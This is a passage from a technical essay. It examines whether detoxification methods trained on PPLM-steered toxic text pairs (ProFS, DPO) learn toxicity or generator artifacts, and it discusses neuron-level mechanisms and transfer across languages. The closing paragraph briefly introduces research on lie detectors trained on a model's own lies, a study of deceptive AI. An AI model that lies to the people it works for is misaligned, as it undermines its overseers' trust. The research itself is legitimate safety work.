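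SVD does not solve the problem. If toxicity varies from pair to pair and the artifact stays constant, the differences lie in a plane that contains both $b$ and $q$. SVD can recover that plane but cannot identify which direction within it is toxicity. An edit that uses two directions, as ProFS does for GPT-2, would delete the whole plane. It would remove toxicity thoroughly, but also whatever the artifact's direction does in ordinary text.

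In principle, subtracting one pair's difference from another's can recover the concept direction, because it cancels a constant artifact $q$ and leaves $(f_i - f_j)\,b$ plus noise. ProFS does not include this step, and the step fails if the artifact grows with the toxicity. That seems likely for steered text, since stronger steering tends to produce both more insults and more repetition. If the artifact is always proportional to the toxicity, $b$ and $q$ act as a single direction, and no calculation on these pairs can separate them.

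### Planted confounds

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect on purpose, though not with steered text. They grouped example texts for ten concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. With the skewed set, a steering vector computed from averages was mostly a topic vector, with a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. It scored 0.306 for steering toward the intended concept on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the natural mix.

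Their remedy uses examples of other concepts. It keeps directions along which the target concept's activations are large and the other concepts' activations are small, and it needs no topic labels. The cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071. The steering score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction.

The remedy works because the other concepts also vary along the topic direction. To remove a generator artifact, the comparison would therefore need to include other steered text, such as harmless text that the same generator wrote while steered toward politeness. If all the comparison texts came from people or an unsteered model, the method would treat the artifact as part of the target concept and keep it.

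*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a naturally occurring case in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, success almost always coincided with the answer "contradiction" and failure with "entailment", so a vector computed from successes and failures captured a preference for one answer over the other. The vector from principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, had the same problem, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

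### ProFS on GPT-2

Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on GPT-2 Medium. They prompted the model with the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored its continuations with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The unedited model's toxicity score was 48.0%. ProFS lowered this to 26.8% with 500 pairs, while DPO lowered it to 36.4% with 2,000.

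| Training pairs | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| 500, half with flipped labels | 51.4% | 28.2% |

ProFS gains almost nothing from increasing the data from 500 to 1,000 pairs. That fits the theory, in which extra pairs reduce only random noise. The remaining toxicity must have another cause. Two directions may be too few to capture it, or they may be partly the wrong ones.

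The edit made the model slightly less fluent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left it at 29.9. Without centering, perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, such as continuing "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and part of a Latin-looking name. Yet its toxicity score was only 9.9%, far lower than that of the centered edit. Detoxify detected little toxicity in the broken text, so a low score does not by itself show that an edit removed only toxicity.

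The effect also depends on which layers are edited. Deleting the difference between the two sides in layers 15 to 24 gave the result of 26.8%, but the same procedure in layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the lower layers process shallower features.

In another experiment, Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B, a larger model, with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. This confounded being preferred with being written by GPT-4. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's in 78.2% of cases, compared with 74.1% for DPO. To validate this judge, they checked that it agreed with 93.2% of the training labels, but a judge that chose responses for their GPT-4 style would have passed the same check.

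Even a clean behavioural result would not identify a unique steering direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, many different steering vectors have identical effects. Some directions have no effect on the later layers, so adding them to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged. In tests on two models and five traits, adding random vectors at right angles to the original made a negligible average difference to the measured traits.

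Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found similar effects even when the vectors pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine of −0.54 in one case. The effects in that case may have been similar only because both were small, but the mathematical argument does not depend on this test. The argument concerns adding a vector, whereas ProFS deletes directions from the weights, but the same lesson applies. An edit can reduce toxicity while also deleting directions whose removal does not change the toxicity score.

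### Why flipped labels prove little

The most striking result is in the last row of the table. When the labels of half the pairs were flipped at random, DPO left the model slightly more toxic than before training, but ProFS worked almost as well as with correct labels. This could suggest that ProFS finds toxicity itself, even when many labels are wrong.

The mathematics suggests a less flattering explanation. Flipping a pair's label turns its difference $d_i$ into $-d_i$. SVD depends on the differences only through the sum

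$$\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

and $(-d_i)(-d_i)^\top$ equals $d_i d_i^\top$, so the sum does not change. ProFS does not need the sign, because deleting a direction also deletes its opposite. Flipping every label would give practically the same edit. The invariance is slightly imperfect because flips move some toxic texts into the average that estimates $\mu$, but the two sides' averages point in almost the same direction.

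This argument does not depend on the two sides differing in toxicity. With an artifact, flipping a label changes the difference from $f_i b + q$ to $-f_i b - q$, and the sum still contains $q$ in full. If the two sides differed only in the artifact, SVD would be just as immune to flipped labels and would recover the artifact. Immunity to random label errors therefore does not remove a systematic confound.

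Ignoring labels can even be a weakness, because the method then finds whichever pattern is strongest. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, demonstrated this with contrast pairs made from movie reviews, in which one text stated that the review was positive and the other that it was negative. Principal component analysis of the pair differences identified the reviews' sentiment well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest, and the same analysis identified the added word with high accuracy but did no better than chance on sentiment.

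Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so under a factor model like the one in ProFS, subtraction should have largely cancelled the word's effect. It did not, presumably because the final word changes how the language model represents the rest of the text. Real activations are not simple sums, so subtraction can leave some of what the two sides share. Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result with a more natural distraction, a sentence giving a fictional character's opinion of the review.

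### Which directions are toxic?

The most direct evidence that ProFS finds toxicity is a list of the tokens that align best with each direction in layer 14 of GPT-2. The first direction yields mostly obscenities. The second yields "damn", "stupid" and "goddamn", but also "really" and "kinda", so it seems to capture casual speech as well as abuse. The third and fourth yield words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which Uppaal and colleagues attribute to context. They use such lists to decide which directions to delete.

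This kind of inspection could rule out an artifact that had its own direction. It would probably miss an artifact mixed into a toxic direction, because obscenities could still top the list for a vector like $(1, 0.8)$. Some artifacts, such as a tendency to repeat earlier phrases, may not correspond to any particular tokens.

It is also unclear which data the list describes. The edits use the PPLM pairs, and the published paper's main text refers to those pairs when introducing the list, but the caption gives the source as 500 samples from RealToxicityPrompts. The caption may be a mistake. If it is correct, the list describes directions from different data than the edits use.

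The appendices do not settle the matter. One describes the datasets, and others repeat the word lists for a second sample and for layer 16, with similar results, again naming RealToxicityPrompts as the source. Uppaal and colleagues also compare subspaces from different random samples and find strong overlap, even when one comes from only 50 pairs. This shows that sampling noise is small, but an artifact present in every pair would produce the same stability. They never compare a subspace from the PPLM pairs with one from RealToxicityPrompts, although their overlap measure would allow it.

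## Inside models trained on steered toxic pairs

A real model may not learn an artifact even if it survives in the difference between the two sides. Two groups have trained models on the PPLM pairs and examined what changed inside them. Lee and colleagues, who made the pairs, trained GPT-2 Medium. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on four models and found that Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only a small part of the effect. Andrew Lee is an author of both papers.

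Uppaal and colleagues reused these pairs to build ProFS, and *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) uses all 24,576 to train multilingual models. A flaw in this dataset could therefore affect several published results.

### How Lee and colleagues made the pairs

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to detect toxicity from GPT-2 Medium's activations. They used 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of each comment. They trained the probe on 90% of the comments, and it classified 94% of the remaining 10% correctly.

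The prompts were sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 generated the harmless continuation of each prompt by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. PPLM generated the undesirable continuation, with the toxicity probe as its guiding classifier.

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the pairs with DPO until the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. This took about 6,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, or 6,700 according to the later conference version. The difference between the two sides of each pair was evidently easy to learn. It could be frequent swearing or a trace of the steering.

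They tested the trained model on the 1,199 challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored its continuations with Perspective, an automated toxicity detector. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose a little, from 21.7 to 23.3. F1, another quality measure based on how many words a continuation shares with the real Wikipedia text, hardly changed, from 0.193 to 0.195.

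The printed examples illustrate the lower score. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity, while the trained one wrote "work. I have been a fan of your work for a long". After "Holy", the original model swore and the trained one wrote "cow". For the first prompt, the obscenity fell from the most probable next word in the original model to the third most probable in the trained one.

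### Neurons that promote toxic words

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP block (also called a feed-forward block), which is a large set of neurons that read from the residual stream and add to it:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $g$ is a fixed function that turns the match between $k_i$ and $x$ into an activation $m_i$. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, multiplied by $m_i$, to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in total.

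A value vector works like a small steering vector that applies only when its neuron is active. It raises the scores of words whose own vectors point the same way. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 value vectors that point most nearly in the direction of the toxicity probe. One in layer 19 promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", so these neurons promote more than swear words.

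Subtracting such vectors during generation reduces toxicity without any training. Lee and colleagues chose a subtraction strength that brought perplexity close to its level after DPO. Subtracting the probe at the last layer cut the toxicity score to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of the layer-19 neuron cut it to 0.305. The probe comes entirely from human comments, yet it achieves about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieves with the steered pairs.

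### A small shift away from toxic regions

DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every parameter Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average size of the change was below 0.00001 for everything except the final layer, which turns activations into word scores.

What did change was how strongly the toxic neurons activated. Their key vectors still pointed the same way, but the residual stream that reached them had moved. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset. Suppose the match $k_i \cdot x$ for a toxic neuron is 2 before training, and the offset $\delta$ has a match of −2.5 with the same key vector. The new match is

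$$k_i \cdot (x + \delta) = 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$$

GPT-2's activation function turns 2 into about 1.95 and −0.5 into about −0.15. When the neuron's input falls from 2 to −0.5, it goes from adding almost twice its toxic value vector to subtracting about 0.15 times that vector.

The offset comes from many tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still add to it because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector has moved by 0.01 away from the offset, the neuron contributes 0.001 toward it. A thousand such neurons contribute 1. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes many small changes because its loss discourages drift from the reference model.

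Lee and colleagues also showed that a small change inside the model can bring the toxicity back, because the training suppresses the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

The conference version adds Llama2-7b, where DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138 through a different mechanism. Neurons in Llama 2 have gates, extra factors that can shut a neuron off, and after training the gates of the toxic neurons were mostly closed. The same pairs can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal changes, so it is risky to infer what one model has learned from the mechanism found in another.

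If steering leaves the same artifact in every undesirable text, the offset may well reflect it, because a single shift can move the model away from both toxicity and the artifact. Lee and colleagues compare the offset with the weight changes that produce it. Comparing it with the toxicity probe would be more useful here, because an artifact is one possible explanation for any large part of the offset that is unrelated to toxicity.

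### Activation patching

Toxic neurons activate less after DPO, but this does not prove that their lower activation reduces toxicity. Both drops could result from something else that DPO changed. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which means running the original model while overwriting only the activations of a few chosen neurons with values from the trained model. If toxicity falls as far as it did after DPO, changing those neurons is enough to produce the effect. If it hardly falls, other changes account for most of the effect.

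Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same 24,576 pairs. For each model, they trained a new probe on the Jigsaw comments, with accuracies from 91% to 96%, and picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with the probe. They patched in each neuron's average activation in the trained model over the 1,199 test prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, so their scores are not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' scores from Perspective.

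The share of DPO's effect that a patch reproduces is

$$\frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score. For GPT-2, patching the 256 neurons lowers the score by 0.080, while DPO lowers it by 0.335, so the share is 24%.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched | Share of DPO's effect |
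|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 117% |

The shares for the four groups, which the next part explains, are calculated from the scores in the paper. Mistral's shares are slightly uncertain because Yang and colleagues also report its score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise them to 18% and 129%.

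Dampened toxic neurons therefore explain at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The share was even smaller when Yang and colleagues counted only neurons whose ten nearest words included a toxic one. They found 59 such neurons in GPT-2 and three in Gemma, and patching them reproduced 19.7% and 0.4% of the effect. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, attributes a larger share of the reduction, 31.8%, to dampened toxic neurons, but it measures changes along a toxicity probe instead of changes in the toxicity score.

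### The four groups

According to Yang and colleagues, the rest of the effect comes from small changes in many neurons. They measure each neuron's contribution to toxicity by multiplying its activation by the alignment of its value vector with the probe. Both numbers can be positive or negative, so the neurons fall into four groups. After DPO, activations fall in neurons that point toward toxicity and rise in those that point away from it, whether they started above or below zero.

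Lee and colleagues had looked at only one of the four groups, the neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations. In GPT-2, patching all of them lowers toxicity to 0.407. Also patching the neurons that point away from toxicity and have negative activations lowers it to 0.216, almost the same as DPO's 0.210. Patching the same two groups has little effect in Llama, where the score is still 0.465. Patching all four groups gives the results in the table, which match or exceed DPO in two models and come fairly close in the others.

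I think this result shows less than it seems to, because of how the groups were formed.

Yang and colleagues patched only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO. These make up 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model, and the rest moved toward toxicity. They suggest that patching can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity.

But the same selection would produce an effect even from pure noise. If training moved each of 100,000 neurons one unit toward or away from toxicity at random, the movements would typically sum to within a few hundred units of zero, and the model would have learned almost nothing about toxicity. The neurons that happened to move away from toxicity would still add up to about 50,000 units, and patching only those could make the model much less toxic.

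The paper's statistics make this a serious possibility. In all four models, the change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with its alignment to the probe (0.004 at most), and Yang and colleagues describe the changes as "largely random". DPO did reduce toxicity overall, so the changes must have some pattern. The patching experiment shows that many small changes are enough to produce a reduction of this size, but it doesn't show that DPO works through these four groups. A useful control would be to train a model on pairs unrelated to toxicity, select neurons the same way and patch those.

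### Did the models learn toxicity?

The best evidence that the models learned more than PPLM's artifacts comes from the test, in which they continue prompts from real web pages without any steering. Their ordinary writing contains no traces of PPLM, so a model that had learned only to avoid those traces would have little reason to swear less. Toxicity nevertheless fell by about half or more in every model, including four that had no part in writing the pairs. The training must have taught them something about toxicity, or at least about toxic words.

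Yang and colleagues' last experiment suggests that toxic words could account for most of what the models learn. In place of the probe, they used the average vector of five rude words minus the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", so the method needed no contrast pairs. They then took the 60% of neurons that aligned best with this vector and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1%. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in Gemma and Mistral, and came within 0.03 of DPO in GPT-2 and Llama.

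A model can therefore achieve a large fall on this benchmark with a concept of toxicity not much broader than profanity. PPLM probably overuses obscenities, so a model that has learned what toxicity is and a model that has learned which words the steered generator favours would both swear less and score well. Prompts that invite polite but hateful continuations would better distinguish the two.

The probe comes from human comments, which makes it a better reference point than a direction taken from the pairs themselves, but it is not independent of the pairs. Lee and colleagues also used it to guide PPLM, which pushed the undesirable text along the probe's direction. They then trained GPT-2 to avoid that text and used the same direction to find the neurons that had changed. The analysis would therefore have looked much the same if the probe had been partly wrong about toxicity.

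Yang and colleagues' new probes don't remove this circularity, because they were trained on the same comments. For GPT-2, the six words closest to the new probe are the same as before, including the stray "holes". The judges are also linked to Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the comments. Jigsaw developed Perspective, and Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw data.

The probe also does not detect changes unrelated to what it measures. DPO could make a model's text shorter, more repetitive or less varied without affecting the toxicity measurements, and neither paper reports length, repetition or variety after training.

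There are some signs that DPO changed more than toxicity. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it more than doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text and raised Gemma's by about 70%, Mistral's by 28% and GPT-2's by 7%. Patching the four groups of neurons left perplexity almost unchanged in every model. If the patching figures are right, much of the damage to ordinary prediction was unnecessary for reducing toxicity. Learned artifacts and general degradation from fine-tuning are both possible causes. But the patching figures are surprisingly good, since holding more than half of a model's neurons at average values should make its predictions noticeably worse.

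Llama 2's F1 score fell from 0.227 to 0.194 after DPO, while subtracting a single toxic value vector lowered toxicity nearly as much and left F1 at 0.225. GPT-2, which wrote both sides of the pairs, scores 0.193, so Llama 2 may have started to write more like GPT-2, although one matching number could easily be a coincidence. Yang and colleagues saw no comparable drop in their models, but they had tuned an extra penalty on drift specifically to preserve F1 and perplexity.

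Neither group trained a model on real toxic text for comparison. They could have cut toxic Jigsaw comments in half, used the first halves as prompts and the second halves as the undesirable continuations, and had GPT-2 write the harmless ones. The two continuations in each pair would then also differ in whether a human or a machine wrote them, so the results would need careful interpretation. Still, if DPO on these pairs produced nearly the same offset as DPO on the PPLM pairs, it would be hard to argue that the offset was mainly a PPLM artifact.

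### Greedy text against sampled text

Greedy decoding produced the harmless text in each pair, so GPT-2 can recognise it from its own probabilities without any concept of toxicity. For the toxic text, Lee and colleagues list a temperature of 1 and a limit of ten candidate tokens, so PPLM sampled each token from the ten most probable, in proportion to their probabilities.

If a randomly sampled token is the model's most likely token half the time, the chance of this happening 20 times in a row is about one in a million. In greedily decoded text, it happens at every token. The real difference between sampled and greedy text is probably larger, because PPLM samples from probabilities that the steering has already altered.

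Because of this gap, DPO could lower its loss by making GPT-2 more confident. Raising the probability of whichever token was already most likely, and lowering the others, would make the harmless texts more probable and the toxic texts less probable. The model would become more predictable without learning anything new about toxicity.

This shortcut can't explain the main result. Yang and colleagues generated their test continuations by greedy decoding, and a model that only becomes more confident keeps the same first choice at every step, so its greedy text would not change. GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.210, so DPO must have changed which words the model ranks first. The mismatch could still have contributed to other effects, such as the higher perplexity.

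The clue should matter less for the three larger models, because the harmless texts contain GPT-2's most probable tokens, not theirs. But greedy text would probably also be unusually predictable to a larger model, so the clue wouldn't disappear entirely.

Repetition is harder to assess because it can occur in both texts of a pair. Greedy decoding tends to produce loops, and the harmless NY 92 text ends its list of professions with "to actors to actors". The steered text for another prompt reads "Hit the Jacks, Hit the Jacks, and Kill the Jacks". *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports that PPLM caused repetition on both of the prompt sets it tested, though it used PPLM to make text less toxic. If both texts in the pairs are about equally repetitive, a model trained on them learns little about repetition.

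The other PPLM settings point to heavy steering. Lee and colleagues list 50 iterations, which appears to mean 50 updates per token, compared with the three to ten that Dathathri and colleagues used. They also gave the steered probabilities 95% of the weight when mixing them with the original ones. A word with a probability of 50% with steering and 0.1% without it would get a value of about 2% before rescaling if the weights were equal, but about 37% with the 95% weight. The original probabilities therefore do little to suppress words that fit the context badly, and we should expect stronger artifacts than in PPLM text made with gentler settings.

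### Who wrote the harmless side?

Published descriptions differ on where the harmless texts came from. Lee and colleagues say that GPT-2 wrote them. Uppaal and colleagues say that the dataset pairs sequences from WikiText-2 with a toxic variant of each, and they label the harmless side "Original Text", which suggests that people wrote it for Wikipedia.

The difference affects how to interpret every result above. If the harmless texts came from Wikipedia, the labels would separate human from machine writing as well as harmless from toxic. A model could then lower the DPO loss by imitating an encyclopedia, and its toxicity would fall because encyclopedias contain little profanity. If GPT-2 wrote both sides, the main remaining differences are the toxicity, the steering and the sampling rule.

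The samples that Uppaal and colleagues print support Lee and colleagues' account. One harmless text mentions "President Trump's son", but WikiText-2 dates from 2016, before Trump became president. Another describes a state road as a short film, which a Wikipedia editor is unlikely to have written. Uppaal and colleagues were probably describing the source of the prompts.

These samples show that a model wrote the harmless texts, but not that it decoded greedily. The release page, *dpo toxic* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), offers the pairs for download but doesn't describe the decoding. Anyone can check by running GPT-2 Medium over the harmless texts and counting how often the next token is the model's most probable one. If it nearly always is, the remedy is to generate new harmless texts with PPLM's sampling rule and no steering, then repeat the DPO training. Any difference in the results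 would show how much the sampling mismatch had contributed.

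## Tests on text the generator never produced

Models trained on the PPLM pairs write less toxic text, but results on similar prompts can't show how much of what they learned is specific to PPLM. A transfer test evaluates the trained model or detector on text that contains the concept without the generator's artifacts. Having learned those artifacts should help little on such text.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the logic of such tests with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did well on new pictures that kept this pattern but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned position instead of shape, which Geirhos and colleagues call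 a shortcut.

For text, the argument only works if generators have different habits, and they mostly do. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested detectors of machine writing on about 2,000 texts from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, three generators that had contributed no training data. The share of texts the detectors missed varied widely between generators. *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors on text from one generator at a time. Scores on GPT-4's text correlated strongly with scores on GPT-3.5's (0.97) but negatively with scores on text from Meta's OPT-66B (−0.48).

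Success on a transfer test is more informative than failure. A learner that succeeds must have learned something besides the artifact, though it may have learned the artifact too. Failure could mean that the learner relied on the artifact, that the new text expresses the concept differently, or that the labels are wrong.

### English training, seventeen languages

The most demanding transfer test of the PPLM pairs so far is across languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach ran DPO using only the PPLM pairs, which are in English, and then had the models continue prompts in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian.

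The prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts. Professionals translated some from English and wrote others to provoke toxicity specific to one culture. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, which were scored for toxicity with Perspective. The toxicity figures below are the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Variety is the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct.

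| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Variety before | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 | 0.825 | 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 | 0.801 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 | 0.803 | 0.743 |
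| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 | 0.781 | 0.660 |

These percentages are much higher than the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If all continuations were independent and equally likely to be toxic, 46.8% would mean about one toxic continuation in 40, and 3.9% about one in 630. mGPT's average toxicity score also fell, from 0.121 to 0.028, so the improvement extends beyond the worst cases.

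The smaller models improved most, probably because Li, Yong and Bach trained them differently. They updated every parameter of mGPT and the small BLOOM, but for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters they trained only small add-on matrices, amounting to less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained the small BLOOM with add-on matrices for the same number of steps, it also stayed more toxic than when they updated every parameter.

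Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%. Some of this rise may come from the reduction in toxicity itself. Around 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and the most natural continuation of an insult is often another insult, so a model that changes the subject looks less fluent by this measure. Higher learning rates removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further. Variety hardly changed in the BLOOM models but fell in the Llama models and most of all in Aya-23. On three tests of general ability in four languages, BLOOM-7.1B's scores changed by less than one percentage point.

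### Why English training changes other languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked for the cause in mGPT's 196,608 neurons, using the method of Lee and colleagues. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments from Jigsaw and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. Of the corresponding neurons, 36 were active on average while mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

Many of the 36 neurons promote related words in several languages at once. One raises the scores of words for sex in languages including English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, and another promotes "corrupt", "propaganda" and the Russian fragment "пропаг". When Li, Yong and Bach lowered the activations of all 36, mGPT's average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons related to sex produced obscene continuations of harmless openings such as "I want to" in English, Chinese,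 French and Spanish.

DPO also lowered the average activity of the 36 neurons in every language, and Li, Yong and Bach conclude that this explains the transfer. Their experiment shows only that suppressing these neurons can reduce toxicity, because they chose how much to suppress them instead of copying the changes DPO had made. Nobody has copied those changes in mGPT, but when Yang and colleagues did the equivalent test in four other models, dampened toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the effect.

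The neurons are also a mixed group. Li, Yong and Bach could not name a toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36, and one of these mainly promotes single capital letters. The probe that selected the neurons classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would have been nearly as accurate. The probe's AUROC of 0.862 on a separate test set shows that it had learned something about toxicity, though it was far from perfect.

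The benefit of English training varied between languages. To see why, Li, Yong and Bach used 200 toxic prompts and their translations to measure how often mGPT's activations for a translated prompt were closest to those for its English original. This measure, called bilingual sentence retrieval, is high when the model represents two languages similarly. Across languages, its correlation with the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation. The correlations for three other models ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data.

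### What this rules out

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models learned only English wording. If DPO had only taught mGPT to avoid the English obscenities that PPLM overuses, along with the odd token such as "holes", its Korean continuations would not have become less toxic, because they contain almost none of those tokens. Spanish is weaker evidence than Korean or Arabic because it shares an alphabet, many word fragments and some vocabulary with English.

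The models may still have learned to avoid little more than profanity, because avoidance of swear words can also transfer across languages. If one neuron promotes words for sex in several languages, training against the English word also suppresses the others.

Some artifacts could carry over between languages in the same way. Macko and colleagues trained detectors to recognise machine-written English news and tested them on news in other languages. They scored the detectors by F1, which penalises misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.93 in English and 0.69 in other languages. It was 0.81 in German and 0.54 in Arabic, which is about what random guessing would achieve. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), the most stable detector averaged 0.97 across languages, 0.02 below its score on the languages it was trained on, while three others lost between 0.07 and 0.16.

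Some artifacts of machine-generated text therefore persist across languages, at least related ones. This also weakens the evidence from sentence retrieval. A model that represents German much as it represents English will apply to German whatever it learned in English, so the correlation would look similar whether the model had learned toxicity or a language-neutral artifact.

Incoherence is one such artifact. Heavily steered text may often drift or break down, and a model could learn to avoid this in any language. But learning to avoid incoherence probably wouldn't make a model stop swearing. And if the model had mainly learned to write more coherently, we would expect perplexity to fall, but it rose.

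A change in register is a more serious rival explanation. The prompts came from Wikipedia, and a model that learned to sound like a reference work or a newspaper would swear less in every language. Some of the printed examples weakly suggest this. After an English prompt that threatens to kill gay people, the trained mGPT treats the threat as a quotation and adds "she said, according to the release". After the Spanish version, it writes that a president has confirmed the deaths of some young people. The Chinese continuation, however, stays in the voice of the person making the threat. Three examples chosen for a paper can't establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test this explanation by scoring the formality of the model's continuations of neutral prompts.

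The greedy decoding of the harmless texts might also contribute, by making the trained models more confident. A more confident model samples fewer unlikely words, including obscenities. This could help explain the results of Li, Yong and Bach, who sampled their continuations, but it could not explain those of Yang and colleagues. The loss of variety in Aya-23 and the Llama models fits this explanation, but the BLOOM models fit it badly because their toxicity fell sharply with no loss of variety.

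A direct test would repeat the DPO training with negative examples that PPLM had steered toward a harmless topic, such as space. If toxicity still fell in 17 languages, something other than toxicity in the training text would have to be the cause.

### Without steered text

Training in one language does not always transfer to others, which makes the result harder to dismiss. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured toxicity in seven. They took the sentences from a dataset of toxic texts with neutral equivalents and used no steered generator in training. For Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model, training on Spanish lowered average toxicity from about 23 to 13 on a scale of 100, while training on English raised it to 25.

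We can't conclude that steered pairs work better, because Beniwal and colleagues had far less data and trained on neutral text alone, so their training never included undesirable text as something to avoid. The task also matters. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made in English usually gave much less protection when attackers translated their prompts, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the transfer of safety between languages unreliable in general.

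The missing comparison is DPO on human-written toxic text with the same prompts, number of pairs and 17 languages. Without it, nobody knows how much transfer to expect from training on text that has no steering artifacts.

### Detectors trained on models' own lies

If manufactured examples are the problem, lie detectors trained on a model's own lies should generalise better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) set out to test this at Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Their study did not use a steered generator, so it bears on steered text only by analogy.

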